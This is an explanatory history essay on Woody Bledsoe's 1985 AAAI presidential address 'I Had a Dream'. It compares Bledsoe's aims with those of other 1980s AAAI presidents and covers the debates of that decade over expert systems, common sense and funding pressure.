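# Woody Bledsoe's "I Had a Dream" and the Long-Term Goals of AI in the 1980s

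## Bledsoe's 1985 address and the field he was speaking to

Woody Bledsoe (1921–1995) was an American mathematician and computer scientist, and an early researcher in artificial intelligence (AI). On 19 August 1985, at the University of California, Los Angeles, he gave the presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society for AI researchers founded in 1979. The address, printed the next spring as *I Had a Dream* (1986), describes a machine Bledsoe had wanted to build for twenty-five years, which would have a body and senses and act like a human being. AAAI invites each of its presidents to give such a talk, usually at its national conference, and several later appeared in its journal, *AI Magazine*. The talks are a good source on what leading researchers thought the field was for.

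In 1985 most of the money and attention in AI was going to something much smaller than Bledsoe's machine.

### Expert systems and the boom

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow task. Exhibition text from the Computer History Museum, dated 1985–86, describes one that the Campbell Soup Company developed with help from Texas Instruments to diagnose faults in the cookers that sterilise food in the can. An invented example of such a rule is "if the cooker is below its set temperature and the steam valve is fully open, then the steam supply is at fault."

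The Campbell program used backward chaining, starting from a possible conclusion and working back to the evidence. To check whether the steam supply is at fault, such a program finds the rule that ends in that conclusion and checks its two conditions one at a time. For each condition, it either prompts the operator to read a gauge or searches for another rule that would determine whether the condition holds. If both conditions hold, the rule "fires," meaning that the program adds the conclusion to its stored facts, where other rules can use it. If either condition fails, the program moves on to the next possible fault.

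This works as long as the specialist foresaw the case. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper about a project that Bledsoe helped to start, gives the example of software with many rules about skin diseases. The rules are useless outside that subject, and the software can't detect when a case falls outside it because it lacks basic facts, such as that inanimate objects don't get diseases. If the owner of a rusty car used it, it could ask about the rust as if it were a rash. Researchers called this failing brittleness.

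Companies bought the programs anyway. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher and former AAAI president, later wrote a history of the field. In its chapter *Boomtimes*, Nilsson (2013) dated the boom to roughly 1975–1985 and put the peak of the excitement, especially about expert systems, in the mid-1980s. George Johnson's book *Machinery of the Mind* describes John McCarthy, the outgoing president, at AAAI's 1984 convention in Austin, Texas. McCarthy had just told a full auditorium about his thirty-year effort to give computers common sense. Afterwards he sat rubbing his eyes, half listening, while an employee of Inference Corporation explained one of the firm's products, the Automated Reasoning Tool (ART). In *The Dark Ages of AI*, a panel at the same convention, McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) spoke of "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years.

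Governments and large companies had also entered the field. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a state-backed programme to build computers that would understand human language, reason and learn. The name referred to four earlier generations of hardware, starting with vacuum tubes. One American response was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium based in Austin. According to UT Austin News' *That Time a UT Professor and AI Pioneer Wound Up on the Unabomber's List*, twenty US technology companies formed it in 1983 and hired a retired admiral, Bob Inman, to run it. In early 1984 Inman made Bledsoe vice president for artificial intelligence. When Bledsoe spoke in Los Angeles in 1985, he was on leave from his university and working for a consortium that American firms had created because they were worried about Japan.

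### What Bledsoe had already tried

Bledsoe had worked on several pieces of the machine himself, starting with reading. In 1959, while at the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, he and his colleague Iben Browning published a program that recognised single printed letters. The letter fell on a grid of 150 photocells, which the two men had grouped at random into 75 pairs. Each pair could be in one of four states: both cells dark, both light, or one of each in either order. During training, the program recorded which states each pair had shown for every letter of the alphabet. When a new letter came in, the program checked the state of each pair, gave a vote to every letter that had produced that state in training, and chose the letter with the most votes. It had no rules about strokes or loops and learned entirely from samples, which made it very different from an expert system.

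In 1960 Bledsoe left Sandia and founded a small company, Panoramic Research, in Palo Alto with Browning and a third colleague. Most of what the public knows about the company's best work comes from *The Secret History of Facial Recognition* (Raviv, 2020), a *Wired* article for which the journalist Shaun Raviv went through Bledsoe's papers. According to the article, Bledsoe proposed in early 1963 to teach a computer to recognise ten faces. The client was the King-Hurley Research Group, a front company for the CIA. Thirteen months later the team had not succeeded with a single face. Bledsoe reported that hair growth, expressions and ageing made the task "beyond the state of the art", and recommended funding a completely new approach.

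In the new approach, people measured the faces by hand. Bledsoe's teenage son and a friend took 22 measurements, such as ear length and mouth width, from each of 122 photographs of about 50 people. A program by Helen Chan Wolf then matched every set of measurements to the right photograph. In 1967, after Bledsoe had moved to the University of Texas, he and Peter Hart of the Stanford Research Institute tried a bigger version with about 800 photographs, two each of about 400 men, and marked 46 points on each photograph. They also had three people match subsets of 100 faces. The fastest person took six hours, and the computer did a similar job in about three minutes. People were better at handling turned heads and bad prints, while the computer was better at handling ageing. The paper on this work was never published, for what Hart called "government reasons".

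At Texas, Bledsoe worked mainly on automated theorem proving, writing programs that find proofs of mathematical statements. The standard method at the time, resolution, turned every statement into one uniform logical form and combined the pieces mechanically, but the number of combinations soon became unmanageable. Bledsoe preferred to give the program some of the tricks that mathematicians use. For theorems about limits in calculus, his group's prover had a special rule for rewriting the quantity it had to make small in terms of quantities already known to be small, as calculus students learn to do.

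By 1985, Bledsoe had spent a quarter of a century trying to get computers to read, recognise people and do mathematics. He had results in each area, but all three problems were still unsolved.

### The machine and the reasons for wanting it

The address begins with Bledsoe's daydream of a machine that had "eyes and ears and arms and legs, in addition to its 'brain'". It could read print and handwriting, understand speech, take part in conversation, write, prove hard theorems and play Ping-Pong. Part of it would sit in a small camera on Bledsoe's glasses, and it would whisper the names of acquaintances through an earplug as he met them in the street. He called it a computer friend, and elsewhere a "computer person".

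Ping-Pong is one of the most demanding items on the list. A player has to see a small, fast ball, predict where it will go and get a bat there in a fraction of a second, and no amount of specialist knowledge written as rules will enable a machine to do that. Bledsoe's idea of human-level AI thus included a body and physical skill, which many later definitions leave out. The personal side of his idea resembles the "computer individual" that Nilsson proposed in 1983, a program that is never turned off and learns from its continuing experience.

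The list is loose as a specification. Bledsoe wanted to see a machine act like a human being, "at least in many ways", but he didn't say how many ways or how well in each. One could call the 1967 face matcher a partial success by this standard, since it was faster than people but did worse on bad photographs. The standard is about behaviour rather than thought. Inman, his old employer at MCC, made the same distinction in 1996 when he told a newspaper that Bledsoe had been trying to make computers think, then corrected himself: "to act as if they think".

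The address is unusual in its account of motives. Bledsoe went through the respectable reasons for building such a machine and said that none of them had been his. He had no objection to money and he loved his country, but he had not dreamed of making money for himself or his employer, of helping his country, or even of helping the poor and handicapped. He was moved by "the wild excitement" of seeing the machine work.

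There is no reason to doubt that Bledsoe felt this way, since he quit a secure job over it, but his account leaves out who paid for the work. Panoramic tried to sell its character reader to an insurance company and a magazine but never landed a contract. According to Raviv, money from CIA fronts kept the company in business. MCC's money came from shareholder companies that expected products, and in 1985 it delivered a program called Proteus to them. So at every stage, the work that excited Bledsoe served someone else's purpose. This matters for a statement of aims because a patron who wants faster searches through mug shots will fund the face matcher but has no particular reason to fund the Ping-Pong player. The article that follows the address in *AI Magazine* Vol. 7 No. 1 (1986) gives a small illustration. Co-written by Bledsoe's old collaborator Peter Hart, it is a prospectus for using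 AI in financial assessments.

### The argument about steps

Bledsoe told the audience that when he "awoke" from the dream in about 1960, some remarkable computers existed but the dream machine's abilities did not, and he admitted that a great deal was still undone in 1985. *Woody Bledsoe* (Ballantyne, Boyer and Hines, 1996), a memorial by three of his colleagues, quoted the address at length, including his reply to people who took the unfinished state of the work as proof of failure. He complained that these critics wanted the field to leap "to infinity" and gave no credit for anything short of the complete machine. He compared AI with research on nuclear fusion and cancer, where researchers also had to work step by step, for decades, towards goals they had not reached.

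This is a sound defence of working in steps. If a problem is hard, we would expect it not to be fully solved after twenty-five years whether or not the researchers are on the right track, so the lack of a full solution is weak evidence against them. Bledsoe could also have extended the comparison by noting that the sun shows fusion is possible, just as human beings show that a physical object can see, talk and play Ping-Pong.

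But the critics had a better argument available than the one he answered. They could grant that progress comes in steps and ask how anyone knows that these particular steps lead towards the goal. Since the 1950s, fusion researchers have had a formula, the Lawson criterion, which relates the density and temperature of the hot gas to the time a reactor must confine it before the reaction gives back more energy than it loses. They can place a new experiment on that scale and see how far there is to go. Cancer researchers can count survivors. AI in 1985 had no such scale. Anyone who claimed that a program that correctly diagnoses soup cookers brings a machine with common sense nearer would have to explain how the one leads to the other, and the comparison with fusion does not explain this.

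Bledsoe's own work on faces shows how hard it is for researchers to tell whether they are making progress. The measurements of 1965–1967 looked like a real step, and in part they were. In 1973 the Japanese computer scientist Takeo Kanade wrote a program that found the eyes, nose and mouth without human help, and methods based on such features dominated the subject for some forty years. But today's systems learn from huge numbers of pictures, without being explicitly programmed to look for a nose. Raviv likens them to Bledsoe's earliest attempt, a variation on the random-pairs method that had failed to recognise a single face by 1964. Some of the later work also survived, and programs still often turn a face to the front before comparing it. In one important respect, though, the method that failed in 1964 was closer to the eventual solution than the one that beat three people in 1967. It needed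 far more pictures and computing power, and nobody at Panoramic could have known that these might be enough.

So the argument defends AI against the charge that it should have finished by now, but it doesn't help in choosing between research programmes. That choice requires looking at what Bledsoe recommended.

### The research he called for

Bledsoe asked for work on large knowledge bases, machine learning, analogy and common sense. All four address the brittleness of expert systems or the labour of writing their rules. They are easiest to understand alongside Cyc, a project Bledsoe had already helped to start by recruiting Doug Lenat, a young computer scientist from Stanford, to MCC. Lenat began Cyc there in 1984.

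Cyc was an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge, the everyday facts about objects, people and time that people use without stating them. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that large programs had always broken down on problems their builders had not foreseen and had taken too much human labour to build. They planned to spend the coming decade on a very large store of real-world facts and rules of thumb, together with methods for reasoning over it. They expected common sense and analogy to help with both difficulties. A program that met a case its specialist rules didn't cover could fall back on more general knowledge, or on a similar case from another subject. A person adding a new entry could start from a similar one already in the store and change only what differed.

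This provides the argument that the comparison with fusion lacked: a specific obstacle, a reason existing programs run into it, and a prediction that as the store grows, entering knowledge should get easier and unforeseen cases should do less damage. Readers can dispute this argument and check it. Its weak point is the assumption that common sense consists mostly of statements that people can write down one by one, and that there are few enough for a team to finish. MCC spun the project off in 1995 as a separate company, Cycorp. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) reported tens of millions of rules after thirty-five years of work, but Cyc never became the generally intelligent program that Lenat had hoped for.

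Machine learning is the item on Bledsoe's list that fits Cyc least, since Cyc's builders began by entering knowledge by hand. Bledsoe had reason to value learning, because his 1959 letter reader had learned from samples at a time when few programs learned anything. In 1985 he was asking a field full of people who wrote rules to take the subject up again, though he did not put it ahead of the other three items. The research programme he put to the society was aimed at the "brain" of his machine. None of the four items has much to do with arms, legs or Ping-Pong, so the body would have to come from other work.

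He also had advice for the young people in the field, who would have to do most of this work. He offered his own example, saying that when he woke from the daydream he decided "then and there to quit my job" and spend the rest of his life pursuing the dream.

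## The aims other AAAI presidents set in the 1980s

Allen Newell gave AAAI's first presidential address at Stanford University on 19 August 1980, five years to the day before Bledsoe's. Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had helped to found the field in the 1950s. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) said that the society's main business was "to help AI become a science", though one with a strong engineering flavour. He spent the talk on the question of what knowledge is, rather than describing a machine.

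### Newell's account of knowledge

Researchers constantly used the word "knowledge" but disagreed about what it meant. A recent questionnaire on how programs should represent knowledge had drawn about eighty long replies, and Newell reported that the respondents agreed on nothing of substance. One respondent called standard practice in the area "the scandal of AI."

Newell started from the fact that engineers can describe the same computer as circuits carrying voltages, as logic handling bits, or as a program handling symbols. Each description works without the others, so a programmer can write good code without knowing anything about voltages. Newell argued that there is another level above the program, the knowledge level, where we describe a system only by what it knows, what it wants and what it can do. A single law, the principle of rationality, connects these. If the system knows that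 one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action.

People use this law all the time. In one of Newell's examples, someone is waiting in a restaurant for a woman who knows where it is and has promised to come. He can expect her to arrive without a theory of how her brain stores the address. If she doesn't arrive, the reason must be what she knows (perhaps she has the wrong evening), a more urgent goal, or something that physically stops her. Newell defined knowledge as whatever we have to attribute to a system for the law to predict its actual behaviour.

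A program stores representations in its memory, and Newell summed up a representation as knowledge plus access. A puzzle he mentions shows the difference between knowledge and access. The task is to cover the 62 squares of a chessboard missing two opposite corners with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. A program that tries out ways of laying the dominoes has far too many to get through. A program that counts colours finds almost at once that the task is impossible, because each domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both programs start with the same knowledge of the board, but the second needs far less work to get the answer from it.

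Newell acknowledged that the principle often fails to predict anything. He proposed that a system with two goals should pick an action that serves both, but there may be no such action. He recalled Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. One door hides a tiger, and the other hides a beautiful rival whom he would have to marry. Even though the princess knows what is behind each door, we can't tell which she will choose.

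The account also does badly where speed matters. Newell admitted that it poorly predicts whether people will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. It would be no better at distinguishing a good Ping-Pong player from a bad one. Newell treated the body as outside the system he was describing, whereas Bledsoe included arms and legs on his list. Newell wanted to understand intelligence in general. He offered the knowledge level as a hypothesis that could turn out to be "dead wrong", and he closed by worrying about how anyone would find out whether it was.

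### Feigenbaum and the power of knowledge

Under Newell's distinction, work that can look like data entry counts as a contribution. He thought MYCIN, a program that diagnosed infections, had contributed mainly by capturing what doctors know, because its reasoning method, backward chaining, was already well understood. MYCIN came out of the Stanford group led by Edward Feigenbaum, who followed Newell as president in 1980–81.

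Feigenbaum does not seem to have given a presidential address. AAAI held no national conference in 1981, and AI Magazine's *Cumulative Index* for its first four volumes lists only a President's Message under his name, a one-page editorial at the front of *Vol. 2 No. 1* (1981). Newell (1980), in *AAAI President's Message*, had reserved the message for "earthly matters" and the address for the science. Feigenbaum's aim for the science comes from his research, especially from a claim he had been making since the 1970s that a program's power comes mainly from what it knows about its subject and much less from its method of reasoning.

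DENDRAL, a chemistry program that his group began in 1965, shows what he meant. It worked out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments the molecule breaks into. Suppose the whole molecule weighs 100 units and the spectrum shows fragments of 57 and 71. Together these weigh 128, which is 28 more than the molecule itself. A chemist knows that a carbon atom joined to an oxygen atom weighs 28, and that molecules called ketones tend to break on one side or the other of this pair. Some copies of the molecule break on the left and some on the right, so both fragments can include the pair, which explains the extra 28. With a rule like this, the program can drop every candidate structure that is not a ketone before comparing any in detail. Without the rule, even a better general search method would still have to consider those candidates.

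This is good evidence for subjects where specialists already know the shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about how to build a machine with wide abilities, because the knowledge in these programs was shallow as well as narrow. *Machinery of the Mind* points out that MYCIN had no model of how the body's organs affect one another. Prospector, a program credited with finding a valuable molybdenum deposit, had rules for identifying rock formations but nothing about how sedimentation works.

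Feigenbaum judged programs by whether they performed like specialists and whether anyone wanted them. One of his companies built a program for the oil company Elf Aquitaine that advised on recovering broken drill bits. A specialist whose knowledge went into it said that it "thinks like I do on my best days every day." Feigenbaum's approach led to many single-purpose programs, which customers could buy without waiting for the general-purpose machine Bledsoe wanted.

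### Dead ducks and common sense

If knowledge is what matters, someone has to find a way to write it down. According to Nilsson (1983), in *Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001*, Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who was president in 1981–82, objected that general sentences such as "all ducks can fly", the obvious choice, fail on exceptions such as dead ducks. "All living ducks can fly" is still false of ducklings, ducks with broken wings and a duck shut in a small box, and nobody can list every case in advance.

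Minsky didn't think the mind worked by deduction from tidy sentences. He called it a "kludge", programmers' slang for a mishmash of parts that happens to work. In the theory he was developing, the Society of Mind, intelligence comes from huge numbers of simple processes called agents, none of which is intelligent alone. A child stacking blocks has an agent BUILDER, which calls on SEE to find a block and on GET and PUT to move it. These in turn call on simpler agents such as GRASP and MOVE. This theory fits Bledsoe's machine better than Newell's account does, because it includes seeing and grasping from the start. But naming an agent SEE doesn't explain how to write one, and computer vision was among the hardest problems in the field. Minsky himself spoke of "a hundred years of hard work" on the way to humanlike machines.

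John McCarthy, who gave his address in 1984, treated the exceptions as a problem to solve with logic. In *1984 NSF proposal for Basic Research in AI*, McCarthy (1984) described his long-term goal as finding ways to formalise common-sense knowledge and reasoning so that a program could use them to achieve the goals people give it. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when we add more, but in common-sense reasoning a new fact can make us withdraw a conclusion. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety can fly, and we drop that conclusion when we learn that Tweety has a broken wing.

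McCarthy's main tool for this was circumscription, which he had published in 1980. In a later version, the rule about birds reads

bird(x) and not abnormal(x) → flies(x)

and the program assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. If it knows only that Tweety is a bird, nothing forces it to count Tweety as abnormal, so it concludes that Tweety flies. A further rule makes birds with broken wings abnormal. Once the program learns about the wing, that rule applies and the conclusion goes. This deals with part of Minsky's objection, because nobody has to mention every exception in the rule about flying. Somebody still has to write the rules about broken wings, death and small boxes.

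McCarthy hoped that about ten thousand such rules would be enough as axioms, with everything else following by deduction. A draft of his address, *What is common sense?* (McCarthy, 1984), includes a reminder that "Ed" (probably Feigenbaum) wanted him to discuss the question "Is it just knowing a million things". After Cyc, ten thousand looks far too low, although many of Cyc's rules are particular facts that McCarthy would not have counted as axioms.

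Newell doubted that programs should reason in logic at all. He thought its proper role was to help researchers analyse what a program knows, and he once said so to McCarthy in public. McCarthy "denied it flat out." In one of McCarthy's own examples, Mary has the same telephone number as Mike, and Pat knows Mike's number. Someone using logic carelessly could substitute Mary's number for Mike's, since they are equal, and conclude that Pat knows Mary's number. But Pat may not know that the two are the same. McCarthy wanted a logic that blocks this false step. Newell thought the difficulty would disappear if the program had a small model of Pat, with a separate store for what Pat knows.

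McCarthy wanted programs that could do "anything intellectual that human beings can do", an aim as broad as Bledsoe's on the mental side but one that left out the body. He compared AI with genetics, where about a century passed between Mendel's pea experiments and the discovery of DNA's structure, and he was unsure how to measure progress along the way. In his private notes, *To do as president*, McCarthy (1983) urged work on fundamental problems over debugging tools and demonstrations, and suggested a workshop on "criteria for judging progress in AI".

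### Nilsson's computer individual

Nilsson gave his address in 1983, the year before McCarthy's. He was then at SRI International, a research institute in California, where he had worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot of the late 1960s that planned its own routes through a few rooms.

Nilsson agreed with McCarthy that knowledge should be declarative, meaning that facts are written as sentences. He saw such knowledge as the core of AI, together with inference, which means deriving new sentences from old ones. This approach is attractive because one sentence can serve many purposes. A robot can use "The key is in the drawer" to fetch the key, to answer a question about it, or to decide against having a spare one cut, whereas a procedure for fetching the key is useful only for fetching it.

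Nilsson addressed several challenges to this view, including Minsky's ducks. Someone who wants to keep using logical sentences can reply with logics like McCarthy's, which let a program draw a conclusion now and withdraw it later. Another long-standing complaint was that deduction is absurdly slow for some jobs. Nilsson's view included a remedy, semantic attachment, which links a symbol in a sentence to an ordinary piece of program or data. A program could prove that "7 is less than 12" from the axioms of arithmetic in a series of steps. With an attachment, it passes the two numbers to the computer's built-in comparison and gets the answer immediately. Similarly, a sentence about whether a box fits through a door could call a routine that works on a stored floor plan.

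That leaves out everything people do without sentences, such as recognising a face or returning a serve. Nilsson could accept this because he saw AI as one of several subjects that bear on intelligent, perceptive behaviour, with declarative knowledge as its particular concern. But this view would put most of Bledsoe's own career, from the letter reader to the face matcher, at the edge of the field or outside it.

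Nilsson also wanted a project that would pull the field forward, and proposed that researchers build a "computer individual" with a continuing existence, which they would never turn off. Building it would force them to solve problems they could put off when they gave short demonstrations. A program that runs for an hour on one problem can keep everything it comes across and discard it all at the end, and its programmers can repair it between runs. If it runs for years, it has to select what to remember and find it again among years of records. It has to detect when an old belief has become false, for instance because a colleague has moved to another office. It will also meet tasks that nobody planned for, so it has to learn from earlier ones.

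Bledsoe wanted his computer friend for its own sake. Nilsson cared more about the research that building a computer individual would force on people.

Nilsson refused to justify robots by an application for the same reason. Suppose a laboratory gets money for a robot because a car maker wants bodies welded. The sensible way to weld them is to bolt an arm to the floor and have it repeat fixed movements, which requires no understanding, so the better the engineers serve the application, the less they learn about intelligence. Nilsson compared AI with nuclear physics in the 1930s, when physicists were studying the nucleus with no practical use in sight. Physicists did not discover fission, the basis of reactors and bombs, until the end of 1938.

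The comparison is weaker than it looks, because it picks out a science that turned out to be enormously useful when many others didn't. The physicists also relied partly on applications. Ernest Lawrence, who built the leading particle accelerators of the decade at Berkeley, raised much of his money by promising radioactive materials for medicine and new treatments for cancer. The better lesson may be that a laboratory can promise its patrons an application and still do basic research, provided that the same machine serves both purposes, as a particle accelerator did but a welding arm doesn't.

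Nilsson revisited the address in "Reconsiderations", a short 2005 article in *AI Magazine*. He withdrew his narrow view of the field's core and acknowledged that much important AI research lies outside high-level reasoning. He still believed in integrated systems, such as mobile robots, which combine many abilities in one machine. That belief had already conflicted with his narrow view of the core in the 1983 address, which made a robot that lives among people for years a leading project for AI but left sight, touch and movement, which such a robot constantly needs, to other fields.

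### Reddy's grand challenges

By 1988 the mood had changed, after the market for Lisp machines, the computers on which many firms ran their expert systems, collapsed in 1987. The president was now Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon, a specialist in speech recognition and robots. In *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Reddy (1988) told the society that it was working in an "era of accountability" and could not rely on past successes for long. Nilsson had refused to justify robots by an application, but Reddy wanted researchers to choose problems that mattered to the nation whenever they could.

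Reddy listed several goals for AI. A chess machine should beat the world champion, for which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin had already offered $100,000. A program should make a major mathematical discovery. A "translating telephone" should let a Japanese speaker and an English speaker talk to each other in real time. A car with sensors should avoid accidents, and Reddy thought that such cars could prevent most of the 40,000 or more road deaths in the United States each year. Systems that learn as people do should be able to read a chapter of a first-year college textbook and answer the questions at the end, and to learn to assemble an appliance by watching a person do it. A small set of machine tools sent into space should make about 80 per cent of the parts for a factory out of local materials.

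Bledsoe's daydream had included several of the same abilities, such as understanding speech and proving theorems. Reddy attached a task to each ability, which made it much easier to tell whether anyone had succeeded. Success is easier to judge for some tasks than for others. A chess match has a winner, and a government can count road deaths. The textbook test is good because somebody else wrote the questions for another purpose. Someone has to judge what counts as a "major mathematical discovery", and Reddy noted that a committee chaired by Bledsoe was still working out the terms of a prize for one.

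Researchers may reach a checkable goal by a route that teaches them little about the rest of AI. The strongest chess programs of 1988 worked mainly by examining enormous numbers of positions. Reddy concluded from this that search can make up for missing knowledge, which is a useful correction to Feigenbaum. But a machine could therefore beat the world champion and be no nearer to holding a conversation. Bledsoe's goal of a single machine was vague, but a program that could only play chess would not have met it.

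The table sets the presidents' aims beside Bledsoe's.

| President | Year | Goal | Route | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newell | 1980 | A science of intelligence | Separate what a system knows from how its program works | A hypothesis, with no settled way to check it |
| Feigenbaum | 1980–81 (message only) | Programs with specialist skill | Collect specialists' knowledge as rules | Performance like a specialist's, and use by customers |
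| Minsky | 1982 | Humanlike machines | Many simple agents working together | No set measure |
| Nilsson | 1983 | A computer individual that is never turned off | Declarative knowledge, inference and integrated robots | Learning and remembering over a long life |
| McCarthy | 1984 | Programs with common sense | New logics and a limited set of axioms | Any intellectual task that people can do |
| Bledsoe | 1985 | A machine with a body that acts like a human being | Large knowledge bases, learning, analogy and common sense | Human behaviour "in many ways", with no threshold |
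| Reddy | 1988 | Six grand challenges | Separate projects of public value | A task for each challenge, such as beating the world chess champion |

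## The dispute over whether human-level AI was a proper research goal

The presidents disagreed about how to build a machine with broadly human abilities and how to test for success, but most of them assumed that AI should aim for one. Some critics thought that nobody could build such a machine, some that promising one would ruin the field's credibility with its sponsors, and some that having one would not improve the world. Critics often failed to separate these objections, although whether a goal is achievable doesn't determine whether pursuing or achieving it would do harm.

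### Whether anyone could build it

The best-known sceptic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, who published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Most AI researchers worked on one ability at a time, or on a small artificial world such as a table of toy blocks, and expected to join the pieces later. Dreyfus argued that intelligence can't be divided this way. In an example from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a boy is looking for his toy box, and "the box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this is a playpen, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. A programmer can add the sizes of pens and boxes, but then the program needs a rule for when sizes matter, and another for when that rule applies. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs and have lived among such objects, so what is relevant stands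 out to them.

The usual reply is that people have general intelligence. This shows that it is possible, but not that a computer can get it from a list of facts. Dreyfus's argument is therefore a bigger problem for a project like Cyc than for a machine that has a body and learns.

Robert Park, a reader in Ohio, had a simpler objection. In *Letters to the Editor* (*AI Magazine*, Winter 1985), he reported asking friends about Nilsson's statement that many AI scientists expected machines to equal human mental abilities within fifty years. A typical answer was that these scientists had been watching too much television. Park doubted that a machine would ever master a language just by listening and observing, as every small child does. Nilsson replied that Park must think either that the technical problems were too difficult or that living things have something special that machines lack. Nilsson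 said he wouldn't bet on either barrier holding.

Arthur Samuel thought the goal was reachable and that researchers were neglecting the way to reach it. In the 1950s, at IBM, he had written a checkers program that improved with practice. It scored each position with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces. It then looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions. If a position scored 5 at first but only 2 after the program had looked ahead, the program reduced the weights of the features that had raised its first score.

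At an international conference in Karlsruhe in August 1983, Samuel (1983), in *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, reviewed predictions he had made twenty years earlier. He had correctly predicted much faster and cheaper computers, including small personal ones. But he had been "completely wrong" in expecting computers to learn from experience and converse freely by 1984. He blamed the field for not working hard enough on learning, which he called AI's central problem. He pointed out that we ask how a child learns to talk, not how to store everything the child needs for talking in its brain.

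Samuel's own evidence doesn't quite fit this explanation. He acknowledged that researchers had done more good work since 1963 than he had thought possible, and a standard handbook of the field gave learning 188 of its roughly 1,300 pages. Learning seems to have been hard rather than neglected. But he was right that it was the obstacle. Programs eventually learned to converse from huge numbers of examples, though they needed far more than a child does.

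Bernard Meltzer made a similar complaint to Dreyfus's but didn't give up the goal. In *Knowledge And Experience In Artificial Intelligence*, his presidential address to a European AI conference in Pisa in September 1984, he argued that researchers had studied knowledge at the expense of experience, and that many of their programs modelled a "ghostly, ethereal world" without space, time or objects. He preferred the example of Shakey, the robot Nilsson had worked on. Shakey kept having to work out similar sequences of actions from scratch, so its builders enabled it to store plans in a general form. A plan for pushing one box into one room could then be reused for other boxes and rooms. The builders had begun with a simulated world but found it inadequate, because a robot has to cope with the unexpected and programmers can hardly simulate what they don't expect.

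This is a better answer to Dreyfus than citing people as an example, because it suggests how a machine might learn the background that nobody can write down. But Shakey's experience was limited to a few rooms and some boxes, so it is weak evidence that the method would work for everything a person learns in a lifetime.

### Whether the goal harmed the field

Shakey's sponsor, part of the US defence establishment, cut off most of the project's funding midway. According to Meltzer, it was not convinced that the work would have military uses soon enough. By 1984 money was plentiful, and researchers instead feared what they would have to deliver in return.

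Roger Schank of Yale University, whose group wrote programs that understood simple stories, thought AI researchers could not tell whether their field was advancing. In *The Current State Of AI* (1983), he complained that laboratories had no agreed goals and often ignored one another's work. He proposed a standard by which a program that doesn't learn "is no AI program." His own group's programs failed it, since they could read the same story three times in a row without getting bored or even noticing the repetition. He compared a new expert system for making paint to the linguistics theses of his student days, each of which applied the latest theory of grammar to one more language. Meltzer also had the impression that laboratories were turning out one expert-system thesis after another. But he doubted Schank's standard, which would exclude most past work in AI.

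Schank also explained why the field couldn't simply return to science. Governments gave little money to philosophy or linguistics, and he thought they would give AI no more if it were only a study of the mind. They funded AI because they expected technology. He concluded that the field's entire future depended on the success of the AI companies.

Samuel listed the pressures this created in an April draft of his talk, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (Samuel, 1983). Graduate students chose topics they could finish quickly, and industry hired away the people most capable of research. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), had given speech recognition five years when, in his view, it needed ten. In his private notes as president, McCarthy agreed that sponsors were distorting the field but thought it "more our fault than theirs". He considered starting a small journal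 of critical reviews to help form opinion on what counted as good work. This makes sense because sponsors choose among the proposals they receive, and if researchers can't agree on which work is good, a sponsor will tend to choose whatever looks useful soonest.

At the "Dark Ages" panel at the 1984 convention in Austin, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the field. In it, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme failed to produce its self-driving vehicles, the Fifth Generation project came to nothing, every start-up failed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects because nobody would pay for anything connected with AI. Some people already called this an "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. McDermott thought it unlikely, but wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.

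Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, had just attended a seminar where members of the public discussed AI, and found their fears as strong as their hopes. They feared surveillance, losing their jobs and becoming cogs in a machine. Waldrop thought researchers should stop making fun of reporters and take a position on these fears, as people expected physicists to do on arms control.

Schank thought the press didn't matter. He was frightened by big companies setting up AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. He feared that when these groups disappointed, the companies' presidents would complain to top officials at the Defense Department. He admitted that he had also promised too much. Ten years earlier, a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had warned him that his aims were very hard, and Schank had replied that he could reach them in ten years, but he had not. Even so, he told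 the audience that expectations were too low, because newcomers were starting to believe that a doctorate meant building another expert system.

Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and a shakeout among the companies, but thought there would be enough successes to sustain government funding. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University argued that AI had already proved its worth. He worried about the belief that a simple design could do anything if it were big enough, with 30,000 rules, for example. He wanted researchers to list what they knew how to do, let others do it, and return to the unsolved problems. He predicted an "AI dusk". He was also the only panellist to object to grand talk about the long-term goal, and recalled with alarm how colleagues used to say they would clone the human mind.

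John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointment would lead to a collapse. He had built R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out the parts and layout for each computer a customer ordered. He argued that a manager who finds that expert systems make mistakes, or that nobody can learn to build one in a day, will be better informed and has no reason to stop paying. That argument holds only if a program saves more than it costs to maintain. When an audience member asked for successful systems other than R1, McDermott could name several but didn't know how much money they had saved. Someone from a large company told McDermott and colleagues that its group of four was already trying to drop the term "AI".

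Some members wanted to split research and applications into separate conferences. Marty Kalin of DePaul University responded in *Letters to the Editor* with a spoof report from a meeting of astronomers in Florence in 1632. In it, "gazers" despise "grubbers" for selling telescopes to merchants, and one grubber asks who else would pay for better lenses.

### Whether reaching it would be good

In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nilsson (1984) argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil. He thought people should welcome this, since most would probably rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs.

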